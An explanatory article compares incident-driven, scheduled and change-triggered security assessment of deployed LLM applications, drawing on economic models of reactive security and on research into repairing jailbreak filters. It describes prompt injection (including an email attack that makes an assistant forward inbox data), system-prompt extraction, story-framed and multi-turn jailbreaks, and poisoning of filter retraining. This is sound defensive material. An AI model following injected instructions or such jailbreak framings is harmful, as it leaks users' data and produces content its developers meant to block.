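# Incident-Driven and Scheduled Security Assessment of Deployed LLM Applications

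## What is assessed, and what sets off an assessment

An organisation can decide when to assess its software for security weaknesses using an incident-driven, scheduled or change-triggered policy. Under an incident-driven policy, it assesses the software after an attack or after someone reports a flaw. Under a scheduled policy, it does so on fixed dates, such as once a year, whether or not anyone has reported anything. Under a change-triggered policy, it does so when the software changes. All three policies are older than LLM applications, which are products that companies build around a large language model (LLM). An LLM is an AI system that generates text in response to written input. LLM applications differ from earlier software in ways that affect the choice of policy.

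### The parts of an LLM application

An online shop's support chatbot is a typical deployed LLM application. A customer types a question on a web page. The shop's code adds its own standing instructions, fetches relevant passages from the help pages and sends everything to the model. The model then generates either a reply or a tool call, such as an order lookup. If it generates a tool call, the code runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, treat all of this, along with stored memory, monitoring and the human operators, as the system that needs securing.

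Each part has its own kind of weakness. The model is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It receives the shop's rules and the customer's message as one run of text, with nothing that reliably separates commands from content.

An attacker may coax the model into repeating its standing instructions, or system prompt. This does little damage if the prompt holds only general guidance, but a good deal if a developer has put a password in it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume that outsiders can recover the prompt. The same applies to other text the customer never sees, such as tool descriptions, which the security vendor SecureFlag counts as part of the same hidden context in *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*.

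Retrieved documents can carry an attack into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the application may later fetch. Retrieval can also return a document that the customer is not authorized to read, even when the model works correctly.

Tools often do more than the job needs. In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, gives the example of a developer who wants the model to read documents and picks a third-party extension that can also modify and delete them. Excessive permissions are a separate problem. A tool with a narrow purpose may still log in to the database with an account that can alter every record, or reach one customer's files through an account that can open every customer's.

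An LLM application also contains ordinary web code, which has the usual flaws. One is SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone enters database commands into an input field. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that attackers gain a new way to do this when the model writes the database query from a customer's sentence.

These weaknesses do the most damage in combination. OWASP describes an assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail, whose developer chose an extension that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker emails the user a message with hidden instructions, and the model follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. A read-only extension would have stopped the attack, as would requiring the user to press "send". The same email could not have caused this leak through a chatbot without mailbox access. Testing the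 model alone therefore reveals little about the security of a product that contains it, so an assessment should cover the whole application.

### How it differs from ordinary software

Conventional code normally gives the same output for the same input, so a test that passes today will pass tomorrow unless someone edits the program. A language model's output is usually partly random, so an attack can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. This is why testers repeat their attacks.

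The model also often belongs to a supplier, who can replace it. In *The Open Source AI Security Series*, written at the firm Bytewhisper Security with funding from a Linux Foundation project, Jekels writes that a supplier's upgrade may change how a model enforces its guardrails, breaks text into units, and behaves under pressure. In a small demonstration in the same article, Jekels put a filter in front of a chatbot to catch hostile messages, then sent it prepared attacks. The filter blocked one indirect and one contextual attack. It gave a third, technical attack a risk score of zero and let it through, and only the model's own refusal stopped it.

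Three prompts prove little about filters in general, but they show that an application's safety can depend on model behavior that the application's developers did not program. Jekels ran the model locally, where it stays the same until the operator replaces it. A company that uses a model hosted by a provider may not have that control, and an upgrade could remove the refusal without any change to the company's code.

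Staff can also change the application's behaviour without a code release. Rewording the system prompt to make the chatbot friendlier, or adding forty articles to the help centre, changes the text the model works from. Jekels warns that prompt edits can accidentally weaken security constraints, and recommends new tests whenever new data comes in. In many companies, neither edit would go through the review that a code release gets.

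### Vulnerabilities, incidents and kinds of assessment

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. This idea of possible use recurs through the many definitions in NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, adds that a vulnerability does no harm unless someone is able to exploit it and has a way to reach it. The case for waiting to assess rests partly on this point, because attackers may never reach some weaknesses.

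An incident is an event in which a weakness caused harm or unauthorised access. Several definitions that NIST records also include events that only potentially endanger a system. NIST's narrower term *cybersecurity incident* covers an event that someone has determined to have an impact on the organisation and that calls for response and recovery. Under that definition, an attack becomes an incident only once somebody has found it. An unnoticed theft of customer records sets off no response, even though it harms the customers just as much.

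Organisations look for vulnerabilities using methods that vary in depth. An automated scan compares a system with a catalogue of known flaws. It is easy to repeat but misses any flaw not in the catalogue. A penetration test is a time-limited attempt by authorised testers to break into a system and report how they did it. According to NIST's *penetration testing*, most such tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one would. Software Secured's *PCI DSS Pentesting Guide* also distinguishes the two methods, saying that testers uncover logic flaws and access-control failures that scans miss. Software Secured sells penetration tests, but the distinction is standard.

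Red teaming is authorised adversarial testing of an AI system, by people or by software. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the bank Capital One, describes how the software version commonly works. One language model writes an attack and sends it to the target, another judges the reply, and the first uses that judgement to reword the attack and try again. Some attacks need only a single message. Others build over a conversation, so a test suite made only of single messages would miss them. For example, a tester who wants the model to play down the health effects of Agent Orange might first request an essay on how terrible they were, and then an essay taking the opposite side.

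These categories overlap in practice. Sending a fixed list of hostile prompts by script is often called red teaming, but it works much like a scan because it checks for attacks that somebody has already thought of. A penetration test of an LLM application may include red teaming of the model as well as the usual attacks on the web code. Two companies that both report an "assessment" may therefore have done very different amounts of testing.

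### The three triggers

An incident-driven assessment begins after an incident or a vulnerability report. The report may come from a customer, an employee or an outside researcher, and it can arrive before any attacker has used the flaw. A scheduled assessment begins on a set date. A change-triggered assessment begins after a change to the model, instructions, data, tools or permissions.

Established rules often require assessment both on a schedule and after changes. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, requires an external penetration test at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications (reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*). Service providers that separate card data from their other networks must test the separating controls every six months and after any change to them,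 according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*. The University of South Carolina's *Penetration Testing Standard* also calls for tests annually and after significant changes. None of these provisions specifies whether a reworded system prompt or a supplier's new model is a "significant" change.

The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, calls for regular reviews of an organisation's threat model (its account of who might attack and how) and for attention to the risks of a new setting. Under the code, developers should also treat major updates as new versions and test them before release, according to a summary by the law firm Ashurst. EN 304 223, a European standard from December 2025, builds on the UK code, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European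 standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). However, a company could review its threat model every quarter without anyone testing the application by attacking it.

"Continuous testing" usually means frequent automated tests, often run at each change, so it is not a fourth trigger. Jekels describes a script that runs a list of attack prompts before each update to an application reaches users. This is change-triggered assessment with a shallow method. If the script also runs every night, it is a scheduled assessment with a very short interval, and can catch a supplier's unannounced upgrade. Either way, the script tries only the attacks on its list. Jekels found that the first list left out a type of attack and had to extend it.

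Monitoring is a separate activity that records what real users send and how the application responds, but nothing is examined until someone reads the records or an alarm goes off. An incident-driven policy depends on monitoring because without it the organisation learns of attacks only when outsiders report them.

### One flaw under three policies

Suppose the shop gives its chatbot a new order-lookup tool on 1 March (day 0). The tool takes an order number and returns the customer's name, address and purchases, but it doesn't check that the order belongs to the person asking. On 20 May (day 80), an attacker gets the chatbot to reveal other people's orders. On 10 June (day 101), a researcher happens to find the flaw and reports it to the shop. The annual penetration test is on 1 December (day 275). For simplicity, assume that every assessment finds the flaw if it is there.

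| Policy | The shop notices the attack | Nobody notices the attack, but the researcher reports the flaw | Nobody notices and nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-triggered | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Incident-driven | Day 80 | Day 101 | Not found |
| Scheduled, once a year | Day 275 | Day 275 | Day 275 |

The change-triggered test finds the flaw before any customer loses data, if the shop runs it before release. The incident-driven policy finds it next if someone notices the attack, but by then the attacker has already taken data on 20 May. If nobody notices, the attacker has another 21 days until the researcher's letter, and without the letter the thefts could continue indefinitely. The attack could plausibly go unnoticed because the tool worked, no error appeared, and each theft looks in the logs like a customer asking about an order.

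The annual test is the slowest of the three in the first two columns, leaving the flaw open for 195 days after the first attack. It also does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. The delay is partly due to the test date, since a test on 1 April would have found the flaw on day 31, well before the attack. Two tests a year, on 1 June and 1 December, would have found it on day 92, at a higher cost.

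The simplifying assumption makes the policies that rely on testing look better than they are. If the test at release misses the flaw, the shop must wait for an attack, a letter or the December test, and if that test misses it too, the next one comes around day 640. Finding the flaw also does not end the exposure window, which runs from the appearance of a vulnerability to its repair. And the change-triggered row depends on the shop knowing that something changed. A new tool is hard to overlook, but if the weakness had come from a supplier's unannounced upgrade on 1 March, nothing would have started the test.

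### Where the policies part

Supporters of incident-driven assessment argue that an organisation should spend its effort where an attack or a report has shown a real weakness, because many vulnerabilities never lead to harm. Those who favour a schedule argue that it should assess at fixed intervals, because it cannot count on hearing about its failures. Others favour assessing whenever something changes, because they hold that new weaknesses mostly arrive with changes. An organisation can use all three triggers, in which case each flaw lasts until the first assessment that catches it, but with a limited budget it still has to decide which to fund most.

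Much of that decision depends on facts such as the detection probability (the chance that a single assessment finds a given vulnerability that is present) and the resolution rate (the share of reported findings that the organisation then fixes). If both are low, the dates in the table for scheduled and change-triggered tests are too optimistic. The decision also depends on how much damage an attacker does before the organisation reacts, and on how many harmful changes nobody recognises as changes.

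The hardest fact to establish is how often attacks come to light without an assessment. OWASP published a new edition of its ten most serious risks for LLM applications in August 2026, and practitioners again put prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP explains that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record. The count would also be low if successful attacks were going unnoticed or if practitioners were overrating the danger, and each explanation favours a different policy.

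There is little direct evidence. No known study compares the three policies on LLM applications, and much of the data on these applications comes from companies that sell security testing and gain when customers test more often.

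## The economic case for reacting to attacks

There is no direct comparison of the policies, so the best-developed argument for incident-driven assessment comes from economic models. It considers a security chief who has a list of weaknesses far longer than the budget can cover. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) argue that attacks are a good guide to which weaknesses should come first. In their example, a software vendor's own testing finds five equally severe vulnerabilities. If attackers are using only one of them, the vendor does better to put more effort into that one than into the others, and it can identify which one by observing attacks.

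Barth and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a defender who keeps a tally of all past attacks and shifts resources gradually can do about as well as one who planned ahead with full knowledge of the system. Their result does not cover chasing the latest bug, which is how security advice often treats reacting. They agree that bug-chasing is probably a bad policy.

### A budget that follows the attacks

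The model represents a system as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows called edges. Each point is a state an attacker can bring about, such as "the web server is compromised", and each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path along the edges, and the attacker collects a reward at every point on the path.

The defender divides a fixed budget among the edges. Money spent on an edge makes that step more expensive for the attacker by an amount that depends on the edge's attack surface, which measures how hard the step is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare this to walling off a hallway with bricks, where a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. If the defender spends d on an edge with attack surface w, the attacker pays d/w to cross it. The return on attack is the total reward along a path divided by the total cost of crossing its edges. The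 defender wants this return to be low, on the theory that attackers who earn little will go elsewhere.

In each round, the defender sets an allocation, and the attacker sees it and picks a path. The defender then learns which edges the attacker used and how hard each is to defend. The defender does not see the rewards or any edge that no attacker has used yet.

Each attack on an edge multiplies that edge's weight by a factor above 1, and before the next round the defender reallocates the budget in proportion to the weights. Edges that have never been attacked get no budget. Edges with a small attack surface gain weight faster, because the same spending protects them more.

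Suppose a system has two edges, each with an attack surface of 1, and attackers have used edge A three times and edge B once. The paper's formula then sets the factor at about 1.53, which gives edge A a weight of 1.53³, or about 3.56, and edge B a weight of 1.53, so A gets 70% of the budget and B gets 30%. The factor falls towards 1 as attacks accumulate, reaching about 1.12 after 99 attacks, so each new attack counts for less. If the factor were very large, the defender would move almost the whole budget to whichever edge the attacker used last, which is the bug-chasing the rule is meant to avoid.

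### The data-centre example

Barth and colleagues illustrate a good allocation with a data centre that has two edges, one from the internet to a web server and one from the web server to a database. They give the web server a reward of 1 and the database a reward of 9. The edge into the web server has an attack surface of 1, and the edge into the database has one of only 1/9, because the database has a simpler interface and is easier to defend. The returns they report imply a budget of 2.

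| Budget on web server edge | Budget on database edge | Return from attacking the web server only | Return from going on to the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 10 ÷ (1 + 9) = 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 ÷ 0, unlimited | 10 ÷ 18 = 0.56 |

The even split is best because it leaves the attacker no route with a return above 1. Guarding only the web server lets anyone who gets past it take the database unopposed, and guarding only the database leaves the web server undefended.

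A planner who knows what each target is worth to attackers can work this out in advance, but one who doesn't can badly misallocate the budget. Barth and colleagues describe a system with many identical-looking targets, only one of which holds anything an attacker wants. The uninformed planner spreads the money evenly. With ten targets, attackers then earn ten times the return they would get against a planner who knew which one was valuable. A reactive defender finds the valuable target because attackers keep going after it.

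### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem is that, for any ε above zero, the return on attack under the reactive rule is, after enough rounds, at most 1+ε times the return under the best fixed allocation that a defender with complete knowledge could have chosen. With ε at 0.1, attackers earn at most 10% more per unit of cost than they would under that fixed allocation.

"Enough rounds" can be a great many. The theorem requires at least

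T = [(13/√2) × (1 + 1/ε) × W]² × ln E

rounds, where W is the sum of the attack surfaces of the edges leading out of the starting point and E is the number of edges. For small ε this grows as 1/ε². Even a tiny system with two edges and W equal to 1 needs about 230 rounds before the guarantee holds at ε = 1, where attackers may still earn double, and about 7,100 rounds at ε = 0.1. Every round is an attack. The formula covers the worst case, and the rule may work well much sooner against ordinary attackers, but a shop that has seen three attacks on its chatbot gets no assurance from the theorem.

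The comparison also leaves out deterrence. It assumes both defences face the same list of attacks, so the attacker's gains are identical and cancel out of the ratio, leaving only the cost of mounting the attacks. If a strong defence on the first day would have made the attacker give up, the theorem does not count the prevented attacks as a benefit.

The rival defender in the proof also sets its allocation once and never changes it, whereas a company that tests every year can reallocate its money each year. Barth and colleagues write that their results stay qualitatively the same against a rival who reallocates a fixed number of times, though they omit the proof for lack of space. However, a testing programme with no end date has no fixed number of reallocations. In another respect, the rival is far stronger than any real tester, because it knows every edge and attack surface from the start.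 The theorem therefore shows that planning ahead doesn't always beat reacting, but it doesn't show whether an incident-driven policy is better or worse than annual testing.

### Whether an LLM application meets the conditions

Barth and colleagues name two conditions for their result: no single attack is catastrophic, and the defender can move the budget without penalty. They also assume that the defender observes the attacks. Their paper predates LLM applications, so judging whether a chatbot meets these conditions requires reasoning from how such products work.

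Whether one attack can be catastrophic depends mostly on the application's permissions. A company can survive a long run of successful attacks on a chatbot that answers questions from public help pages, because most of them would only embarrass it. The shop would probably also survive its faulty order-lookup tool, which leaks one customer's order at a time. But an assistant whose database account can alter every record might do all the damage in a single conversation. Barth and colleagues concede that reacting is ill-suited to such cases because there is no next round in which to apply the lesson. A company may well run both kinds of application, and a single release that adds a new tool can make a harmless one dangerous.

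Staff can change some of an LLM application's defences within the hour, for example by rewording the system prompt or switching off a tool. Other changes are slower. A company that rents its model from a provider can't retrain it after an attack, and its prompt writers may not be able to redesign its database permissions. The company can therefore move its budget freely only among the defences it controls and has the skills to change.

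The model also assumes that each unit of spending makes an attack a little more expensive and that no amount of spending closes an edge completely. Barth and colleagues chose this to suit a manager's view of many weaknesses at once, and they note that repairing a single bug would be closer to a sudden jump in the attacker's cost than a gradual rise. Prompt injection fits the assumption fairly well, because filters and narrower permissions make it harder without ending it. The flaw in the shop's order tool does not fit, because a single check that the order belongs to the customer would close it, and the shop could add that check before any attack.

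The hardest assumption to meet is that the defender sees every attack. In the model, the defender learns the attacker's full path after each round, but in a real application an indirect prompt injection may leave only an ordinary-looking tool call in the logs. Under the rule, the defender spends nothing on an edge until someone has seen an attack on it, so an attacker who goes unnoticed can use the same route indefinitely at no cost. Barth and colleagues therefore put monitoring first in their practical advice.

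Pham and Cid (2012), in *Are We Compromised?*, treat this kind of detection as a form of security assessment. They extend an existing game about long-running covert intrusions by letting players test the game's current state. On that view, a defender who wants to react to hidden attacks must sometimes look for them, so reacting is not an alternative to assessment.

### The iterated weakest link

Böhme and Moore (2010) make a similar case with a model in which a defence blocks an attack outright, so it covers the single-repair situation that the graph model leaves out. They start with an example from payment cards. When UK banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell as the banks had expected. But the fraudsters moved to the next weakest links, cash machines abroad and purchases made without the card present, much faster than the banks had foreseen.

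In the model, a defender owns an asset worth $1 million that earns 5% each round. There are 25 possible attacks. The defender expects the cheapest to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on up to $39,000. Any successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The attacker knows the true cost of every attack and uses the cheapest one that the defender has not blocked, if it is profitable.

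The defender can only estimate the cost of each attack, and the true costs vary around those estimates. Böhme and Moore call this spread the level of uncertainty. At level 1 the standard deviation is $1,000, so the defender gets the ranking of attacks by cost roughly right. At level 4 it is $4,000, and an attack that looks expensive may be one of the cheapest. Böhme and Moore then compare a defender who must choose all defences at the start with one who can add more after seeing each attack.

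| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One investment only** | | | | |
| Defences bought at the start | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
| **Later investment allowed** | | | | |
| Defences bought at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
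| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

Without uncertainty, the option to wait is worthless. The defender blocks the 11 attacks that cost $25,000 or less, and nobody has a reason to try the others.

At level 1, the defender who gets only one chance buys a twelfth defence as a precaution, suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds and earns a 31.2% return on security spending. The defender who can add more later starts with nine and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but earns a 52.8% return. The return is the losses avoided minus the spending, divided by the spending. The table therefore implies that the one-chance defender spends about $18,600 a round and loses an average of $600 to attacks, while the other spends about $15,400 and loses $1,500. Waiting for attacks to reveal some of the weak links saves more in spending than it adds in losses.

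At level 4, a defender with only one chance to block attacks blocks none. Blocking the 11 attacks that looked cheapest would leave 14 open, with a 79% chance that at least one of them actually costs less than $25,000. The attacker would then use that attack in every round, because the defender could not block it later. Counting both spending and losses, this plan costs about $36,000 a round on average, against $25,000 for doing nothing. Blocking enough attacks to be safe would cost more than the $25,000 it saves.

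A defender who can invest later avoids this problem. They can reasonably start with seven defences, then block the one additional cheap route that each attack exposes. This leads to about four attacks over the model's 25 rounds. For Böhme and Moore, a breach in the news may therefore be a side effect of a sensible strategy rather than a sign of incompetence.

This conclusion depends on conditions much like those in the graph model. The defender must notice the attacks, survive them and be able to add defences cheaply. When Böhme and Moore add a one-off cost for changing the defences, a defender facing moderate uncertainty buys more defences at the start. For an LLM application, this favours early work on anything expensive to retrofit, such as separating one customer's data from another's, while filters and prompt wording can more easily wait.

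### The value of waiting

A related argument comes from finance. A company that can postpone an investment holds what economists call a real option, the opportunity to invest without the obligation. The option has value because the company may learn more before it decides. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied this idea to security in 2003 and called the result a wait-and-see approach. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) restates the argument that the more uncertain a company is about what an investment will save, the more the option to defer is worth, and the more it can make sense to wait until a breach resolves the uncertainty.

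Suppose the shop thinks there is a 50% chance that its order tool has a flaw that attackers will exploit. Rebuilding the tool's access controls would cost $40,000. If the flaw exists, it will cost the shop $10,000 a month for a year.

Rebuilding now would save $60,000 on average, for a net gain of $20,000. But the shop could also wait a month. If there is no flaw, it spends nothing. If there is one, it loses $10,000, rebuilds the tool, and avoids the other $110,000, which leaves it $70,000 better off than if it had never acted. The average gain from waiting is therefore $35,000, which is $15,000 more than the gain from rebuilding now.

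Rebuilding now becomes the better choice if the shop is less uncertain. If other retailers report attacks on the same kind of tool and the shop raises its estimate to 90%, rebuilding now gains $68,000 on average and waiting gains $63,000. Gordon and colleagues argue that companies should share information because what a company learns from others reduces the value of deferring investment, so it invests sooner.

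The example also assumes that the shop will notice an attack within the month. If the shop has only a 50% chance of noticing and otherwise never finds out, the average gain from waiting falls to $17,500, less than the gain from rebuilding immediately.

Companies appear to behave this way. The retailer Target discovered a major breach in December 2013 and said in its next annual report that it would accelerate a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-enabled payment cards and card readers. Gordon and colleagues examined this breach and three others, at Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, and found that companies raised their security spending immediately and substantially after a major breach. They also found that these breaches often hurt a company's earnings in the same year but usually had little long-term effect on measures such as its share price.

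That finding fits the condition that no single attack is catastrophic, at least for large companies. It is weaker support for waiting as a policy. The survival of four well-known companies after breaches is little evidence that smaller ones would survive theirs. Target's conduct shows that companies put off investments, but they might do so for bad reasons as well as good ones.

### Costs that fall on other people

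These calculations count only what the defender gains and loses. When someone steals customers' addresses from the shop, the customers bear much of the harm. Böhme and Moore acknowledge that their model ignores such harm to others, and that a policy response may be necessary even where an individual defender is right to spend less on security.

By their figures, a defender at level 1 who can invest later is about $2,300 a round better off than one who can't, but suffers 3.7 more attacks per hundred rounds. The harm to other people from these extra attacks exceeds the defender's saving if each attack does them more than about $62,000 of harm, two and a half times the defender's own loss of $25,000. A leak of a whole customer database could easily do that much harm, while a leak of one address would do far less.

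Companies seem unlikely to make this correction themselves. The executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave little if any weight to harm outside the company when deciding what to spend on security. An LLM application that handles other people's data may therefore need more assessment than its owner would choose on economic grounds.

### Buying the information sooner

In these models, waiting is rational because the defender is uncertain and learns mainly by being attacked. An assessment is another way to learn, and whether it is better than waiting for attacks depends on its price and on how much those attacks would cost.

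For the shop, a test that always finds the flaw if it exists would be better than waiting at any price below $5,000, which is half of the first month's $10,000 loss because the flaw has a 50% chance of existing. If poor monitoring meant the shop would notice an attack only half the time, the test would be worth up to $20,000, or four times as much. A test that often misses flaws would be worth less.

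*The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) builds this idea into the weakest-link model. Before a system's release, its developers can pay for rounds of design review and security testing. These reduce the developers' uncertainty about which attacks are cheapest, and fixing the problems found makes the attacks more expensive.

The system starts at uncertainty level 16, twice the highest level in the earlier table. With no reviews or tests, the best plan is to put up no defences in advance and react to everything, for a return on security spending of 25.1%. A single review and a single test raise the return to 34.5%. Eight reviews and 24 tests bring it to 44.6%. With 25 of each it slips to 42.6%, because the additional rounds cost more than they add. (Returns in the two papers aren't comparable: with no uncertainty and no reviews or tests, the later model gives 33.5%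 where the earlier one gives 51.5%.)

Information accounts for less than half of the improvement. Heitzenrater and colleagues calculate that a defender who starts with perfect knowledge but does no reviews or tests earns a return of 33.5%. Free and perfect information is therefore worth 8.4 percentage points of the total gain of 19.5. The other 11.1 points come from repairs, which make the system more expensive to attack. With eight reviews and 24 tests, only three of the expected attacks still cost less than the $25,000 that a successful one is worth, compared with ten before. An assessment that produces a report but no repairs would forgo those 11.1 points.

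The model also favors testing by assuming that developers correctly fix every flaw they find and that the tenth round of testing works as well as the first. It covers only new software before release, where Heitzenrater and colleagues set the cost of fixing a flaw in the phase that introduced it at a hundredth of the cost of fixing it in operation. A shop that tests its order tool before launch on 1 March can get that saving, but by the annual test in December the tool has been live for nine months and the shop pays the full cost of any repair.

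## Repairing LLM applications from reported attacks

The economic models assume that a defender who sees an attack can respond effectively. In an LLM application, responding takes several steps, and the work is most useful when one report lets the organisation stop many related attacks too. Research on filters suggests that this is sometimes possible, depending heavily on the kind of weakness.

### From report to repair

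Suppose the shop receives two reports in June. One is the researcher's letter about the order-lookup tool. The other is from a customer who noticed that the chatbot will write convincing scam messages when asked for them as part of a story. The customer has found a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets a model to produce something its developers meant it to refuse.

Both reports first have to reach someone who can act on them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks people in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to send jailbreaks to a dedicated address, with enough detail for its staff to replicate them. For an LLM application, this detail includes the whole conversation and when it took place, since the output may depend on earlier messages, the documents the application fetched and the model version.

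Staff then try to reproduce the problem, which may take many attempts because the model's output varies. If the scam request works in 20% of attempts, someone who tries it five times has a 33% chance of seeing only refusals and could dismiss a genuine report. Staff need 14 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, or 149 if the request works only 2% of the time. The order-tool flaw is easier to confirm because staff can call the tool directly with another customer's order number, without going through the model.

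Next they judge severity. The order tool flaw ranks first because it exposes real customers' addresses and the attack works every time. A flaw with a low success rate can still be serious, because an attacker can automate the attempts.

Until lasting fixes are ready, the shop can switch off order lookup and ask customers to phone instead, and it can add a crude rule that rejects the wording in the scam report. To fix the order tool, the shop needs to add the missing ownership check. The scam problem needs something that recognises such requests in other wordings, usually a trained filter.

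The shop then retests, and the varying output can mislead it here too. If a fix cuts an attack's success rate from 20% to 2%, there is a 75% chance that 14 attempts in a row will fail, even though the attack still sometimes works. The shop needs about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The retest should also include ordinary requests, in case the fix has broken them.

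Finally, staff look for variants of the same weakness. The tool that handles returns may lack the same ownership check. The chatbot may also write scam messages for a film script, or give other forbidden help inside a story. If the shop skips this step, it may discover each variant only after a separate attack.

### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) claim in *Rapid Response* that a few observed jailbreaks can be enough to block related ones. They point out that people had broken even strong defences within hours of release, and therefore propose that developers watch for new jailbreaks and adapt quickly instead of relying on a fixed defence to resist every attack.

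Peng and colleagues' benchmark covers six jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, a defence is adapted using one or more successful attacks, and the benchmark then measures how often new attacks succeed. Familiar attacks apply the same strategy to new harmful requests. Unfamiliar attacks use a variant that was not among the examples, such as a different code for disguising the request. The attacks targeted three language models, each behind an input guard, which is a separate model that allows or blocks each request.

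One example isn't enough to train a guard, so Peng and colleagues generate more, a step they call proliferation. A language model summarises the strategy behind the observed jailbreak, then writes a new attack in the same style with a different harmful goal. They ran this 1,000 times per strategy. Many of the results were poor imitations, but the method doesn't need all of them to be good. The most effective of the five defences they tried was guard fine-tuning, which trains the guard further on the generated attacks and an equal number of harmless requests.

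With a single example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of unfamiliar attacks by more than 15. At these reductions, an attack that had worked 60% of the time would work about 0.25% of the time if familiar and 4% if unfamiliar. Much of the gain came from proliferation. Without it, attacks of both kinds together still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when the guard trained on the full set.

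Peng and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules from the examples. With one example per strategy, these rules cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold. They lost more of their effect on unfamiliar variants than the fine-tuned guard did, so they are a plausible temporary block while staff train a better filter.

Peng and colleagues found that all five defences also made the systems refuse more harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Guard fine-tuning caused the smallest increase, but the test probably understates how often it would refuse harmless requests elsewhere. Its training included harmless requests from WildChat, which the original guard had most likely never seen, and they acknowledge that this explains part of the result. A shop whose customers write quite differently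 would need to count wrongful refusals in its own traffic.

The benchmark also assumes that someone can identify a successful jailbreak after it happens. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence adapts may design attacks around it. Like Barth and colleagues, they also doubt that reacting to attacks is enough where a single failure can do great damage.

### Evidence from filters in use

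Anthropic adopted the method in 2025 for its Claude Opus 4 model, whose safeguards include filters that block help with biological weapons. When someone finds a jailbreak, staff rank it by severity and aim to strengthen the filters within "days to weeks", according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). This shows that a major developer trusts the approach, but the report gives a target and does not record actual repairs.

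The best evidence of repairs to a live product comes from Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Some of them work at Sangfor, the security company that sells the filter they studied. Between April and June 2026, 15 new kinds of threat got past the filter, and an automated process repaired it against 14 of them. Each repair they timed took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

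The process resembles Peng and colleagues' method, with more checks. Staff confirm the threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models use these to write about 4,000 harmful and harmless requests. Other steps discard faulty requests and select those that the current filter misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. The company then trains a new version of the filter on the selected requests and all the data it kept from earlier repairs. It deploys the new version only if the F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any old one. F1 falls both when the filter misses harmful requests and when it blocks harmless ones.

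Ming and colleagues report both kinds of error for two of the repairs:

| Threat | Version of the filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with gambling | Original | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| | Repaired | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | Original | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| | Repaired | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The original filter missed most of the gambling requests. It caught the role-play attacks, but did so by blocking most role-play, harmless or not. A repair can therefore reduce both missed attacks and wrongful refusals, provided the training data include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Over six rounds of repair, the filter's scores on six general safety benchmarks stayed about the same or rose by up to 3 points.

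These results support repairing a filter from examples, but they don't show that one example is enough. A small company might wait a long time for 30 examples of the same attack. The measured time also starts when staff confirm a threat, so it excludes any time attackers had already spent using it. The process failed to fix one threat, which used a language that the models writing the training data handle poorly. It also covers only single requests or single exchanges, not attacks that build up over a conversation.

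How well a repair protects against new attacks also depends on which attacks the defence learned from. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) tested a different defence that learns from combinations of known jailbreaks. Some combinations protected well against unseen attacks, and others much less. A company with one report can't choose which attack its defence learns from.

Attackers may also exploit the repair process itself. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that hostile reports making up 1% of the training data could make a retrained filter block nearly all harmless requests of a chosen kind, or let most harmful ones through. Partly for this reason, Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each threat.

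### What a filter cannot repair

A filter suits requests that the application should always refuse, such as requests for scam messages. In the shop's order tool, however, the question "Where is order 5512?" is legitimate from the customer who placed the order and an attack from anyone else. Training a filter on the text can't separate the two because the words are identical. The ownership check in the tool's code stops the attack however it is worded.

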